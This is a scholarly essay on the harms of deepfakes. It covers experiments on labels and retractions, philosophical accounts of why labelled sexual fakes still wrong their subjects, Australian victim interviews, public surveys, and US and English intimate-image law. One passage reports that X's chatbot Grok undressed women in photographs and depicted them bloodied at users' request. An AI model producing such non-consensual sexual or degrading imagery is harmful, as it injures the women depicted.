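Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, found a similar split between belief and opinion. They showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One had a genuine video of her discussing Christian values. The others used a misleading caption, simple editing or a deepfake to suggest falsely that she welcomed only, or mainly, Christian refugees from Ukraine. The deepfake was the least credible version, scoring 2.37 out of 7 against 3.78 for the genuine video. But it was the only false version that clearly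 lowered people's view of her integrity, from 4.06 to 3.54.

Nobody had told these viewers that the video was fake, so they only suspected it. The deepfake also made them more inclined to believe that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees. Some of their lost regard for her may therefore have come from believing the claim while doubting the video, which is reasonable because a clumsy video can support a true claim.

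*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,085 people saw fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos, whether or not AI had made them, substantially damaged people's attitudes toward the politician and their voting intentions, but text-only fakes did not. More hopefully, a journalist's fact check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

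This conflicts with the Pelosi and Buma results, in which fact checks did not restore reputations. One difference is that the politician in Dan's study was fictitious, according to Weikmann and colleagues. Participants had no earlier opinion of him, so once the fact check had debunked the scandal, they had nothing left to hold against him. A fake of Pelosi might stir up feelings that people already had about her, which a fact check doesn't address.

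Dan's finding about text would be good news for the teacher, whose false conviction appeared only in a typed answer, but other evidence points the other way. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that deepfakes were about as credible as false claims in text or audio. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found no conclusive evidence that deepfakes are especially persuasive, though many of the studies did not compare a deepfake with the same claim in writing.

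### Accusations that a retraction undid

Written accusations can do damage, as Mickelberg and colleagues found when they tested whether people still dislike someone after an accusation is retracted. In three experiments, each with about 300 Americans, participants read 27 short statements about a man called John. Most were dull, such as that he liked singing in the car. For some participants, one statement accused him of something bad, and some of them later read a retraction, such as "John did NOT have an affair with his best friend's wife". Everyone then rated how likeable he was.

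John was accused of having the affair in the first experiment, of kicking his dog hard in the head in the second, and of cutting down his neighbours' favourite tree while they were out in the third. All three accusations made people like him less when nobody retracted them. After a retraction, people who had read about the affair or the tree liked him about as much as people who had never read the accusation. The dog accusation had a small lasting effect.

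Earlier work was just as mixed. In a 2020 study by Ullrich Ecker and Arista Rodricks, participants read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, and they fully revised their opinion of him once they learned that it was false. Four experiments that Mickelberg and colleagues published in 2024 also found no lasting effect. But Emily Thorson found in 2016 that people still thought less of a politician after learning that a claim that he took money from a convicted felon was false, as long as he belonged to the party they opposed. In another study, people still judged a hospital patient more negatively after a diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression was retracted. So if a chatbot invents a mental illness for someone, a correction may not fully repair the harm.

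When Mickelberg and colleagues combined their results, they found no reliable lasting effect. But they could not show that the effect was zero, and a small effect would be easy to miss with groups of about 100 people.

The disagreement looks smaller when the same calculation is applied to both kinds of experiment. The table shows how much damage an accusation did relative to the control group, and how much remained after a warning or retraction.

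| Experiment and measure | Damage, uncorrected | Damage left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky, specific warning, share judging Carter guilty | 76.1 points | 36.7 points | 52% |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, specific warning, average guilt rating | 2.43 | 0.91 | 63% |
| Mickelberg and colleagues, affair, likeability | 0.74 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Mickelberg and colleagues, kicked dog, likeability | 1.51 | 0.31 | 79% |
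| Mickelberg and colleagues, felled tree, likeability | 0.69 | None | All |

Retraction removed about four fifths of the damage from both the accusation of an affair and the accusation of kicking a dog, although Mickelberg and colleagues report full recovery for the first and continued influence for the second. The remaining damage was statistically detectable only for the dog accusation, which had done twice as much harm to begin with, so the differing verdicts can mislead. The real contrast is between warnings that removed half to two thirds of the effect and retractions that removed four fifths or more.

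### Why a retraction might work better than a label

The most important difference is probably in what people learned. People who read the retraction "John did not have an affair" learn that the accusation is false, while people who read "This video is a deepfake" learn only that the recording isn't genuine. A man whose confession was faked may still have taken a bribe. After a deepfake warning, the proper answer to whether he did is "impossible to say", and some people will take that to mean "maybe". The European Commission distinguishes authenticity from truthfulness, and an AI label addresses only authenticity.

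If this is right, telling readers what did not happen should help the subject more than telling them how the content was made. A notice reading "no court has convicted this person" should help the teacher more than one reading "AI-generated". Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that "manipulated" reduced belief more than "AI-generated" is consistent with this. But the Pelosi and Buma fact checks count against this explanation, because they refuted the videos' content in detail and people's opinions still didn't recover.

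The gap explanation accounts for some of the pattern. Somebody must have driven the car that hit the woman, but people can judge how likeable a man is without explaining an event. People can also explain bad behaviour in many ways, so they may find it easier to revise their view of a person than their account of an event. However, one result does not fit this explanation well. Mickelberg and colleagues deliberately added statements that the accusation would explain, such as that the neighbours' tree was gone. Withdrawing the accusation left the missing tree unexplained, but people still forgave John.

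Expectations about groups are another possible explanation. People may find it easy to believe that a local official took a bribe or that a politician from the other party took dirty money, and hard to stop believing it afterwards. John belonged to no group in particular. The retracted diagnoses also fit this explanation, since many people are prejudiced about mental illness. It would mean that corrections work worst for people others already think badly of.

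The measure also matters, because guilt ratings measure what people think happened and likeability ratings measure how they feel about a person. But viewers thought less of von der Leyen, Pelosi and Buma after watching videos they doubted, so opinions don't always recover while beliefs persist. Those three were real people in videos, whereas John was a name in a list of sentences. No experiment described here presented the same accusation against the same person in both a video and a list of sentences, then compared a label with a denial. That would be the obvious next test.

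None of these experiments is close to the student's case, in which classmates share a clearly labeled fake nude of her. Her classmates may fully accept the label, and there is no accusation to retract. *AI-Generated Deepfakes*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that sexual deepfakes of politicians affect how credible and competent the politicians seem, but it gives no figures. Such ratings would also not measure any distress the picture causes the student.

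### What labels do to trust in genuine content

Warnings can make people doubt true content as well. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the generic warning in front of the unaltered film of Carter, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Viewers trusted the film less, though they did not become significantly more likely to call it a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using generic warnings at all.

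A false specific warning did more damage. When viewers were told that the original film was a deepfake, the share who judged Carter guilty because of it was 65.8%, down from 89.7% without a warning. The same false warning about the influencer's genuine confession lowered the figure only from 83.3% to 78.9%. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) found that accusing an authentic political video of being misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility for three days, but did not change people's views on the policy. False labels therefore give some help to anyone who wants to dismiss genuine evidence.

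Barari and colleagues found that, even without labels, participants often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

Doubt about a fake can spread to the material presented with it. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people who had read the warning also rated the voiceover that introduced the witness as less reliable, although the warning was about the video. Labels may, however, make unlabeled content more believable. In this *implied truth effect*, people who see labels on some false posts may take the absence of a label as a sign that a post is true. Spearing and colleagues showed each person only one video, so they could not test which effect is stronger.

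The implied truth effect is more dangerous than general doubt for a person shown in a fake, because platforms fail to label so many fakes. General doubt may even help that person, but it would hurt a woman who needs the police to believe her genuine recording of someone threatening her.

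## Harm to the person depicted when nobody is deceived

The experiments on known fakes measured what viewers thought of the person shown, not what that person went through. The student already knows that the body in the picture isn't hers, so a label gives her no new information. She still has reason to complain after her classmates have read the words "AI-generated", so false beliefs can't be the only source of harm.

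Several philosophers think the person depicted in a fake has a complaint even if nobody believes it, because the fake can both hurt and wrong her. Hurting someone is different from wronging them. An honest bad review hurts an author without wronging him, and someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out.

### Feelings that survive knowing better

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social media site X had its chatbot Grok undress women in photographs. Some users defended the results as "no more real than a Tom & Jerry cartoon". The philosopher Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, replies to them. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

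1. A realistic image can provoke strong feelings in someone who knows that it isn't real.
2. People identify with pictures of themselves, so a picture that looks like the student's body affects her much as a real one would.
3. Somebody chose to strip her without asking, and the contempt or wish for control behind that choice is real.
4. The picture can therefore injure her without anyone believing it.

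Feelings that conflict with a person's beliefs are called "recalcitrant". Someone at the top of a tall building may know they are safe and still fear falling. The British MP Jess Asato, who saw fake images of herself undressed, told the BBC that she knew they were AI but that "viscerally inside it's very, very realistic". Fisher compares this with virtual reality, where women can suffer badly when other users assault their avatars, even though nobody has touched the women themselves.

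The point about contempt shows that the student's humiliation is a response to something that happened, since her classmate chose to make a fake nude from her picture and show it to people she knows. A sceptic might otherwise dismiss her distress as a mistake, like fear at the top of a safe building. Without that point, Fisher would have shown only that fake nudes upset people, not that the distress is warranted.

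The evidence on the severity of the harm is weaker. Fisher cites research that likens the psychological effects of sharing nude or sexual images without consent to those of sexual violence, but that research covers such sharing in general and doesn't show that an image everyone recognises as fake is as harmful.

### Whose permission a fake needs

Fisher's argument is mostly about distress. Other philosophers have tried to explain why the student would have a grievance even if she were not distressed.

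Benn (2025) points out in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that consenting to an act does not mean consenting to a picture of it. If a landlord uses a hidden camera to film a couple having sex, the recording wrongs them, because they agreed to the sex but not to being filmed. Benn argues that consent to the picture is also required when somebody turns an ordinary photo of a person into pornography. The result is still an image of her, both because it looks like her and because it was made from a photograph of her. The connection to a real photograph matters to people more than they might expect. Benn cites the critic Susan Sontag, who thought that we would prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another fine portrait by Holbein.

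Benn also explains why defamation and privacy don't quite capture the wrong. A fake image of a child suffering abuse doesn't discredit the child or intrude on the child's real private life, but making it still wrongs the child. This conflicts with the view of legal theorists who call such images privacy violations, though Benn thinks privacy itself is ultimately a matter of consent.

De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that people have a broader right to some influence over how realistic digital copies portray them, because their faces and voices are closely tied to who they are. On this view, a deepfake is wrong mainly when it shows someone in a way they would not be willing to appear.

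*Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives the clearest account of why a label doesn't make a deepfake acceptable. Suppose a man owes a friend £50 and intends to pay, but the friend first steals his chequebook, forges his signature and cashes a cheque for exactly £50. The amount is correct, but the friend has still wronged the man, because only the man had the authority to sign. Kirkpatrick thinks people have a similar authority over the use of their face and voice to generate new performances. A classmate who labels the student's picture "AI-generated" is like a forger who admits to the forgery, and the admission doesn't make it acceptable.

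The comparison makes a persuasive case that a wrong remains, but it helps less in judging how serious that wrong is. If the friend had written "forged" across the cheque, the bank would have refused it and the man would probably have been only annoyed. Finding out how much harm remains despite a label requires asking people who have been depicted in labelled fakes.

### What victims describe

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) examines whether fake sexual images do the same damage as the abuse of real intimate images. It draws on interviews with 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Fifteen were victims of someone who had made or shared a fake sexual image of them, or threatened to. The other ten had done this to somebody else.

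Much of the damage was the same. Poppy felt violated, exposed and betrayed. Stella drank heavily and came to feel partly responsible for what a man had done to her. Kim left social media and found it hard to be in a room with people. She also received threats to come to her workplace and to kill her mother. Ashanti wanted somebody to tell her that the image was completely gone, but nobody could. The threat alone harmed Zara, who lived with the possibility that someone would share a picture.

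Flynn and colleagues link other harms to the images being fake. Victims worried about who thought the pictures were real and felt it was up to them to prove otherwise. Someone had posted fake images of Taylor on a page in her name on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual content. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side hustle.

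The table sorts the main harms by whether they also occur with real images and whether they would still occur if every viewer saw and believed a label marking the image as fake. The last column is an inference, since the interviews did not cover labelled fakes separately.

| Harm | Also found with real images? | Would it survive a perfect label? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling violated by the use of one's likeness | Yes | Yes |
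| Not knowing who has the picture, or whether it will return | Yes | Yes |
| Blame and moral judgement from others | Yes | In part |
| Damage to work and relationships | Yes | In part |
| Worry about who thinks the picture is real | No | No |
| Having to prove that it is fake | No | No |

A perfect label would remove the harms specific to fabrication, because they depend on doubt about whether the image is real. The feeling of violation and the loss of control would remain, and victims of real images describe these too. A fake exposes no real body, but these interviews otherwise give little support to the claim that it does less harm than a real image "because it's fake."

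The interviews don't settle the matter either. The sample is small, and a recruitment company found the participants among people who had agreed to take part in research. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same interviews, reports that 33 people who said they qualified were invited and 25 accepted. Those with the worst experiences may have stayed away. Only four of the victims were men. Each person was interviewed once, so the interviews can't show how the harm changes over time. They also can't show how common any of it is. Many of the accounts involve people who believed the picture or might have, so these accounts are weaker evidence about fakes that deceive nobody.

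None of the studies described here directly compares victims of real and fabricated images. Flynn and colleagues compare their interviews with earlier published research on real images, which used different participants and questions. A direct comparison should be feasible, since surveys have put the share of adults who have been victims of sexual deepfakes at between 1.8% and 14.1%. Researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions and record how far each image spread and who believed it.

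The interviews with perpetrators complicate the point about contempt. Louis said his group "thought it was fun" and that nobody would get hurt. John and the people he was with didn't care because they assumed it would never get back to the woman. Malik was surprised at how easy the tool was to use. These men don't sound as if they set out to degrade anyone, though people who describe their own bad behaviour have reasons to make it sound careless. Some philosophers would say carelessness is enough to degrade someone. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) call making such videos "virtual domination" because it turns real people into digital toys, and someone can treat a woman as a toy without hating her. The man who sent Stella fake images of herself seems to have wanted to control her. He told her that the pictures were of her, and that nobody else would know whether they were.

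### The burden of disproving

According to a political legend, Lyndon Johnson was losing a race for Congress in Texas and told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson said he knew, but he wanted to make the man deny it.

Rini and Cohen, who think the story is almost certainly untrue, update it with a deepfake. A video of the act spreads, and most people realise that it is probably fake but laugh anyway. Opponents come to rallies in pig costumes. Eventually the politician has to deny it at a live televised press conference. Rini and Cohen call this *illocutionary harm*, which means wrongly forcing a person to say something they would not have chosen to say. They consider it a harm even if every listener accepts the denial at once.

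This seems right, but for most people the harm will be small compared with what Flynn's participants describe. The politician in the story can rely on the public to believe him. Zara expected it to be her word against someone else's, and Emilia had to sort things out among people who didn't know the photo was fake.

Stella dreaded having to explain herself to a male police officer, and asked how she could prove that the woman in the picture wasn't her. A fake nude is harder to disprove than most falsehoods. The teacher can point to the court's records, but no record exists of what somebody's body looks like, and the most convincing way to show that a nude picture is fake would be to describe or reveal the real body.

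As long as the picture kept a label marking it as fake, the student would have little need to deny that it was real. She might still have to tell her parents, report her classmate and ask people to delete the file, and so talk about a subject she never chose to raise.

A fake can also force the person it depicts to address something true. Rini and Cohen imagine a fabricated video from 2001 in which the actress Portia de Rossi, who had not yet come out, announces that she is a lesbian. Even if everyone soon learned the video was fake, reporters would ask whether its content was true, and she would be in much the same position as the patient whose diagnosis leaked.

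Occasionally a fake makes the person depicted doubt their own memory. Rini and Cohen describe an experiment in which people saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Participants were willing to sign false confessions, and many made up reasons why they might have cheated. People are more likely to doubt their memory of a game than whether they posed naked, so the danger is mainly with fakes of ordinary events.

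### What the public thinks

For sexual fakes, most people seem to share the philosophers' view that deception is irrelevant. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos. Respondents judged pornographic ones made without consent to be extremely harmful, and labelling the videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. For other deepfakes, a label made a substantial difference. Surveys of the public can't measure how much a fake hurts its subject.

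*Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The 18 scenarios varied who made the video (a partner or a stranger), what it showed the respondent doing (performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and why it was made (for harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Each respondent judged three scenarios.

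Across the scenarios, a median of about 90% of respondents thought that making the video was unacceptable, and about 94% objected to sharing it. Content and purpose both changed the answers:

- When a partner made a video of the respondent playing a sport, for entertainment, 32% objected.
- When a partner made one of the respondent saying something, also for entertainment, 45% objected.
- When a partner made a sexual video for their own pleasure, 82% objected, and this was the least unpopular of the sexual scenarios.

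Respondents were more tolerant of partners than of strangers, unless the partner meant harm. They were also uneasy when the purpose didn't fit the content, as when a stranger, for sexual pleasure, made a video of someone playing a sport. The most common reason for objecting was the lack of consent. One respondent wrote that "my body and how it looks belongs to me", which is close to Kirkpatrick's view. Only about 53% objected to someone searching for such a video, so many people seem to blame those who make and spread fakes far more than those who search for them.

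The sample came from an online panel, and people may react differently to watching a video than to reading a sentence about one. The scenarios also didn't say whether viewers would know the video was fake, so Kugler and Pace's results are better evidence on the effect of a label.

A larger survey, *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), found similar patterns among 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents condemned AI-generated sexual images made without consent, although few knew much about the technology. They objected more when the target was a partner rather than a celebrity, and when the maker meant to distribute the image rather than keep it for personal use. The two surveys' findings on partners are compatible because Brigham and colleagues found that people gave partners more leeway as makers of a video, while Henry and colleagues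 found that people thought partners deserved more protection than celebrities as targets.

Public opinion is a poor guide to how much any one victim suffers. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues showed 1,925 adults in the same three countries computer-generated nude images of people of different races and asked how much harm the person shown had suffered. Participants thought that women suffered more than men, and male participants saw less harm than female participants. American participants thought that creating such an image harmed a Black woman less than a white or East Asian woman, though nothing in the scenario could justify that difference. A severity rating based on opinion polls would build the same prejudice into a company's priorities.

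### Fakes without sex, and a fake that nobody sees

Most of the philosophical work is about pornography, so it is worth trying the argument on other cases.

Suppose a colleague makes an AI video in which the teacher admits, in her own voice, to hitting a pupil. He writes "AI-generated" across it and posts it in the staff group chat as a joke. She never agreed to this and would probably hate to watch her own face say those words. De Ruiter asks whether she would be willing to appear this way, and she clearly would not. Kirkpatrick's theory treats the video the same way it treats the student's picture. Kugler and Pace's results on labels suggest that the public would be more forgiving, and that view seems closer to the truth here. The teacher can call the video a nasty joke without revealing anything about herself, and the worst outcomes depend on someone cropping out the label or on colleagues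 thinking less of her in spite of it. She has suffered some dignitary harm, but the greater danger is to her reputation.

A cartoonist who draws the minister as a pig shows at least as much contempt as the teacher's colleague, but the drawing doesn't look like a recording, so it doesn't give the minister or anyone else the uncanny experience that Asato describes. Contempt alone therefore can't explain why the student's case is serious. Realism isn't necessary for serious harm either. If her classmates passed round a crude sexual drawing of her, it could hurt her a great deal, because it is about her body and she has to see them every day. Realism makes the injury worse and rules out the reply that it's only a drawing.

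Kirkpatrick takes the hardest case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man uses photos that a woman has posted online to make a pornographic video of her, and the technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. Fisher's account of distress doesn't apply here, because she feels none. Kirkpatrick argues that the man still wrongs her, as a trespasser wrongs a householder even if he leaves everything as he found it. Kirkpatrick thinks a fantasy would be different because it creates nothing outside the man's mind, but concedes that some people see the video as an extension of fantasy and may not be persuaded otherwise.

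Brigham and colleagues asked respondents about a case close to this one, in which a partner makes a sexual video of them for private pleasure. Respondents had to assume that they would never know about the video, and 82% still objected. Some may have been worried that it would be shared. One who didn't object wrote that it was fine "as long as it doesn't get shared".

The disagreement over private fakes matters less for a harm taxonomy than it seems. Losing control over one's own image is part of dignitary harm, so a private fake belongs in that category even if the person depicted never feels anything. In practice, nobody can guarantee that a file will stay private. The company behind an undressing app can't tell which users will keep the pictures to themselves, so it has no good reason to treat private requests as harmless.

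### Whether this would condemn all cruel satire

If a fake can injure someone without deceiving anybody, then apparently so can much comedy, such as Hustler's parody of Jerry Falwell. Satirists don't ask for permission, and a politician who could block every portrayal he disliked would have little to fear from them.

Kirkpatrick answers by separating depiction from simulation. A caricaturist draws her own interpretation of a politician, whereas a deepfake system processes his face and voice to produce a performance that appears to be his. On this view, people have a right to stop others from simulating them, but not from interpreting them. This distinction protects the pig cartoon but gives awkward results in other cases. The minister's umbrella-tax video is a simulation, so it would wrong him even though it is labelled and harmless. A painter who worked by hand from the student's holiday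 photo to produce a perfectly realistic nude would apparently be depicting her, although the method would probably make no difference to her.

Consent alone can't separate the cases, since the minister didn't consent either. De Ruiter also asks whether a deepfake deceives viewers and what its maker intended. By these tests the umbrella tax example is acceptable, but the student's picture also looks better than it should, because it is labelled and her classmate may say, like the men in the Australian interviews, that he was only having fun. De Ruiter would have to answer that the student's objection outweighs the other two considerations, and then it is unclear why the minister's objection would not.

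Benn has a better reason for treating them differently, which is that sex creates a special demand for consent. A relative can agree to surgery for an unconscious patient, but nobody can agree to sex or pornography on the patient's behalf. That demand covers a fake nude but not a fake tax announcement. Sex may be too narrow a category, though. Grok's users also had it show women covered in blood and bruises, and those pictures degrade the person's body even without nudity. Benn thinks that other uses of someone's image may need consent too, including advertisements and perhaps political speeches, in which case some satire would also need it.

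The most workable reply is that a fake does serious dignitary harm, even when labeled, if it is realistic, shows the person's body in a sexual or degrading way, and lacks that person's consent. The student's picture meets all three conditions. The pig cartoon isn't realistic, the umbrella tax example isn't sexual or degrading, and Hustler's parody of Falwell was about sex but didn't show him having it. A photorealistic AI video of Falwell and his mother in the outhouse would meet all three, even with "parody" printed across it.

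A realistic nude of a minister, made by a satirist to mock his vanity, would also harm him, though some people will think that a politician should have to put up with it. If Asato's account is typical, holding office doesn't seem to make such images less hurtful. Satire would also lose fairly little without the realistic image, because the satirist can make the same point by drawing him naked.

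## Intimate-image laws: when a "fake" label is no excuse

The student would probably lose a defamation case, because her classmates know that the nude picture of her is fake. A criminal complaint is more likely to succeed. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish a realistic fake nude of someone without their consent, and prosecutors do not have to show that it fooled anyone. England and the EU also have rules on intimate fakes. Most of these laws don't mention labels, so it isn't always clear whether an "AI-generated" label helps the person who posted the picture.

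### Real and forged images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Act makes it an offence to knowingly publish authentic intimate images online, and a separate offence to knowingly publish *digital forgeries* online. Digital forgeries are computer-made intimate images of an identifiable person that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Intimate images include those that show uncovered genitals, a woman's nipples or sexual activity. When the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove four things.

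| Element | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or consent | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the image | The person did not consent to publication |
| Earlier exposure | The person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting | Same |
| Public concern | What the image shows is not a matter of public concern | Same |
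| Harm | The publisher intended harm, or publication caused it | Same |

The privacy test suits a photo taken in a bedroom but would fail for the student, because nobody ever photographed her undressed and the holiday photo behind the fake may have been public. Congress instead made consent the test for forgeries, which is close to the philosophers' view that the wrong is using her likeness without permission. The Act also provides that consent to the making of an image is not consent to its publication.

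The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. Only reputational harm normally depends on what other people believe, so the student's humiliation would be enough even if every classmate read the label. Her classmate could not avoid liability by saying that he was only having fun, as some men in the Australian interviews did, because actual harm is enough even if he did not intend it. When the person shown is under 18, prosecutors need not prove harm or a lack of consent, but they must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone sexually.

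The earlier-exposure element is loosely worded. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, notes that "what is depicted" could mean the body or the sexual activity rather than the particular image. On that reading, people who have sold nude pictures of themselves might have no protection. The phrase is even stranger when applied to a forgery, because the body shown usually isn't the victim's.

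The student's case could also fail on the word "publish", which the Act does not define. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that a court might decide that sending an image to one other person is not publishing it, though one federal court has counted Twitter direct messages as publishing activity. A group chat falls between a private message and a public post. American judges may resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

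### A shorter sentence for threatening a forgery

The Act also makes it a crime to threaten publication in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. These are the maximum prison terms:

| Offence | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an image of an adult | 2 years | 2 years |
| Publishing an image of a minor | 3 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish an image of an adult | 2 years | 18 months |
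| Threatening to publish an image of a minor | 3 years | 30 months |

Congress therefore set the same maximum prison term for publishing a fake image as for publishing a real one. For threats to publish, the maximum is six months shorter if the image is fake, which is a quarter less when the person depicted is an adult and a sixth less when they are a minor.

The reason for this difference is hard to find. The U.S. Senate's first *TAKE IT DOWN Act* bill (2024) had a single offence for real and fake images, and threats carried the same penalties as publication. That September, Senator Cory Booker blocked the bill because he feared it was too broad, and two months of negotiation followed. Fox (2024), in *Booker signs onto amended anti-deepfake bill he previously blocked*, reports that the new draft covered more kinds of website and required clearer notices to users, but does not mention penalties.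 The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025) lists the threat offences in its section-by-section analysis without explaining the difference. No one explained it in the House debate of 28 April 2025 either, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025).

Statements from members of Congress support equal treatment of fake and real images. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote that forgeries lead to humiliation, public shaming, depression, self-harm and suicide. María Elvira Salazar, the bill's sponsor in the House, told the chamber, "Even though the images are fake, the consequences are very, very real."

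Threats to publish a forgery may carry a shorter sentence because people can truthfully deny a fake picture but not a real one. However, a fake nude is hard to disprove, and a blackmailer can threaten a forgery of anyone who has a photo online. The committee's report describes extortionists who have no picture when they make the first threat. If one of them claims to have a real nude, he is apparently threatening to publish an authentic image and risks two years in prison. If he has a forgery ready and says so, he risks 18 months. Congress seems unlikely to have intended this, and the six-month difference looks more like a by-product of redrafting than a judgment that fakes do less harm.

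### How an image looks and what viewers believe

The 2024 bill covered a fake if a reasonable person "would believe the individual is actually depicted". That test is close to the one in defamation law, and a clearly labeled fake would often have failed it. The enacted version asks whether the fake is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. Miers notes that this test can apply even if no viewer thought the image was real. Because the test depends on how the image looks to an ordinary viewer, a fake can meet it even if forensic software could detect it or the woman's boyfriend would notice a missing tattoo.

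If the student's classmate had posted a photorealistic nude with "this is AI" in the message above it, the picture would be a digital forgery, because it would still look like a photograph. In the actual example, the words run across the picture. The classmate's lawyer could argue that the image "as a whole" includes the words, and that genuine photographs don't carry them. A prosecutor could reply that anyone can stamp "AI-generated" on a genuine photograph, so the stamp doesn't distinguish the two. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument, because otherwise a man could avoid prison by adding a label that leaves the body looking just as real.

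The Act does not cover a sexual cartoon of the student, or a crude edit such as her face pasted onto a pornographic performer's body with the wrong skin tone and a visible line at the neck. Either could still hurt her badly, but juries can check whether an image looks realistic, and requiring realism keeps caricature out of the criminal courts. The requirement should also exclude fewer victims as good fakes become easier to make than bad ones.

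The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the "indistinguishable" test may not apply to removal. The removal rules mention "intimate visual depictions" but not digital forgeries, so the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that they don't cover fakes at all. That would be strange, since members of the House spoke of removing fake images as the whole point of the bill. It is more natural to read a forgery as one kind of intimate depiction. Because the word "indistinguishable" appears only in the definition of a forgery, a woman might then be able to have a crude edit removed even though nobody could be prosecuted for posting it.

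### The DEFIANCE Act

Under the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a newer bill in the U.S. Congress, a label would be no defense in a civil lawsuit. An image that meets the bill's definition would count as a forgery "regardless of whether a label", accompanying information or the setting implies that it isn't authentic. The bill keeps the "indistinguishable" test, so it would still exclude cartoons and obvious edits. It would clearly cover the student's picture.

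The bill's findings go further and state that labels do not mitigate the harm. That is too strong, since a perfect label would remove the harms that come from doubt about whether an image is real. But the rule can be justified without that claim, because the violation and loss of control that victims describe would remain.

The bill would let victims sue, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't expressly do. A 2022 federal law already lets people sue over real intimate images, but *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, says it is unsettled whether that law covers forgeries. Congress's separate criminal offences for real and fake images could even count against victims of fakes, because a court might infer that the 2022 law covers only real images.

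Under the DEFIANCE Act, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly:

- disclosed a forgery,
- made or kept one in order to disclose it,
- asked for one and received it, or
- simply made one, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented and that making it had harmed her or was likely to.

In the first three situations, she would have to show that the defendant knew or recklessly ignored her lack of consent, but she wouldn't have to prove harm. The last situation resembles the philosophers' example of a fake that nobody else ever sees. A maker who could guarantee secrecy might escape liability because harm would be unlikely.

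For real images, the bill allows a claim only over disclosure, so it would cover more conduct when the image is fake. This is probably because a couple may film themselves innocently and the wrong comes later, whereas somebody who generates a nude of a classmate has already done something wrong. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does the reverse for threats, with slightly lower penalties when the image is fake. The bill would set the same damages for real and fake images, at $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead choose her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later, and the court could let her use a pseudonym.

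The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026. An earlier version passed the Senate in July 2024 but died in the House, and this one may do the same. On 17 November, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) described it as stalled. Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, was asking House leaders for a vote. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, warns on its campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before its December break.

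### England and the EU

Since January 2024, a single offence in England and Wales has covered sharing real and fake intimate images without consent. It applies to any photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state, and a computer-made image counts if it appears to be a photograph. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, or two years if the person sharing it wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or did it for sexual gratification.

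Threatening to share such an image also carries up to two years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the picture exists, so the law covers blackmailers who are bluffing. The maximum sentence is the same for real and fake images, whereas American law sets a lower one for threats involving fakes.

A newer offence, in force since February 2026, covers making a realistic intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make one. The maker need not share the picture or mean any harm. A reasonable excuse, or a reasonable belief that the person consented, is a defence. Neither English offence mentions labels. As in America, the main question is whether the image looks like a photograph, so the label on the student's picture would probably not help her classmate.

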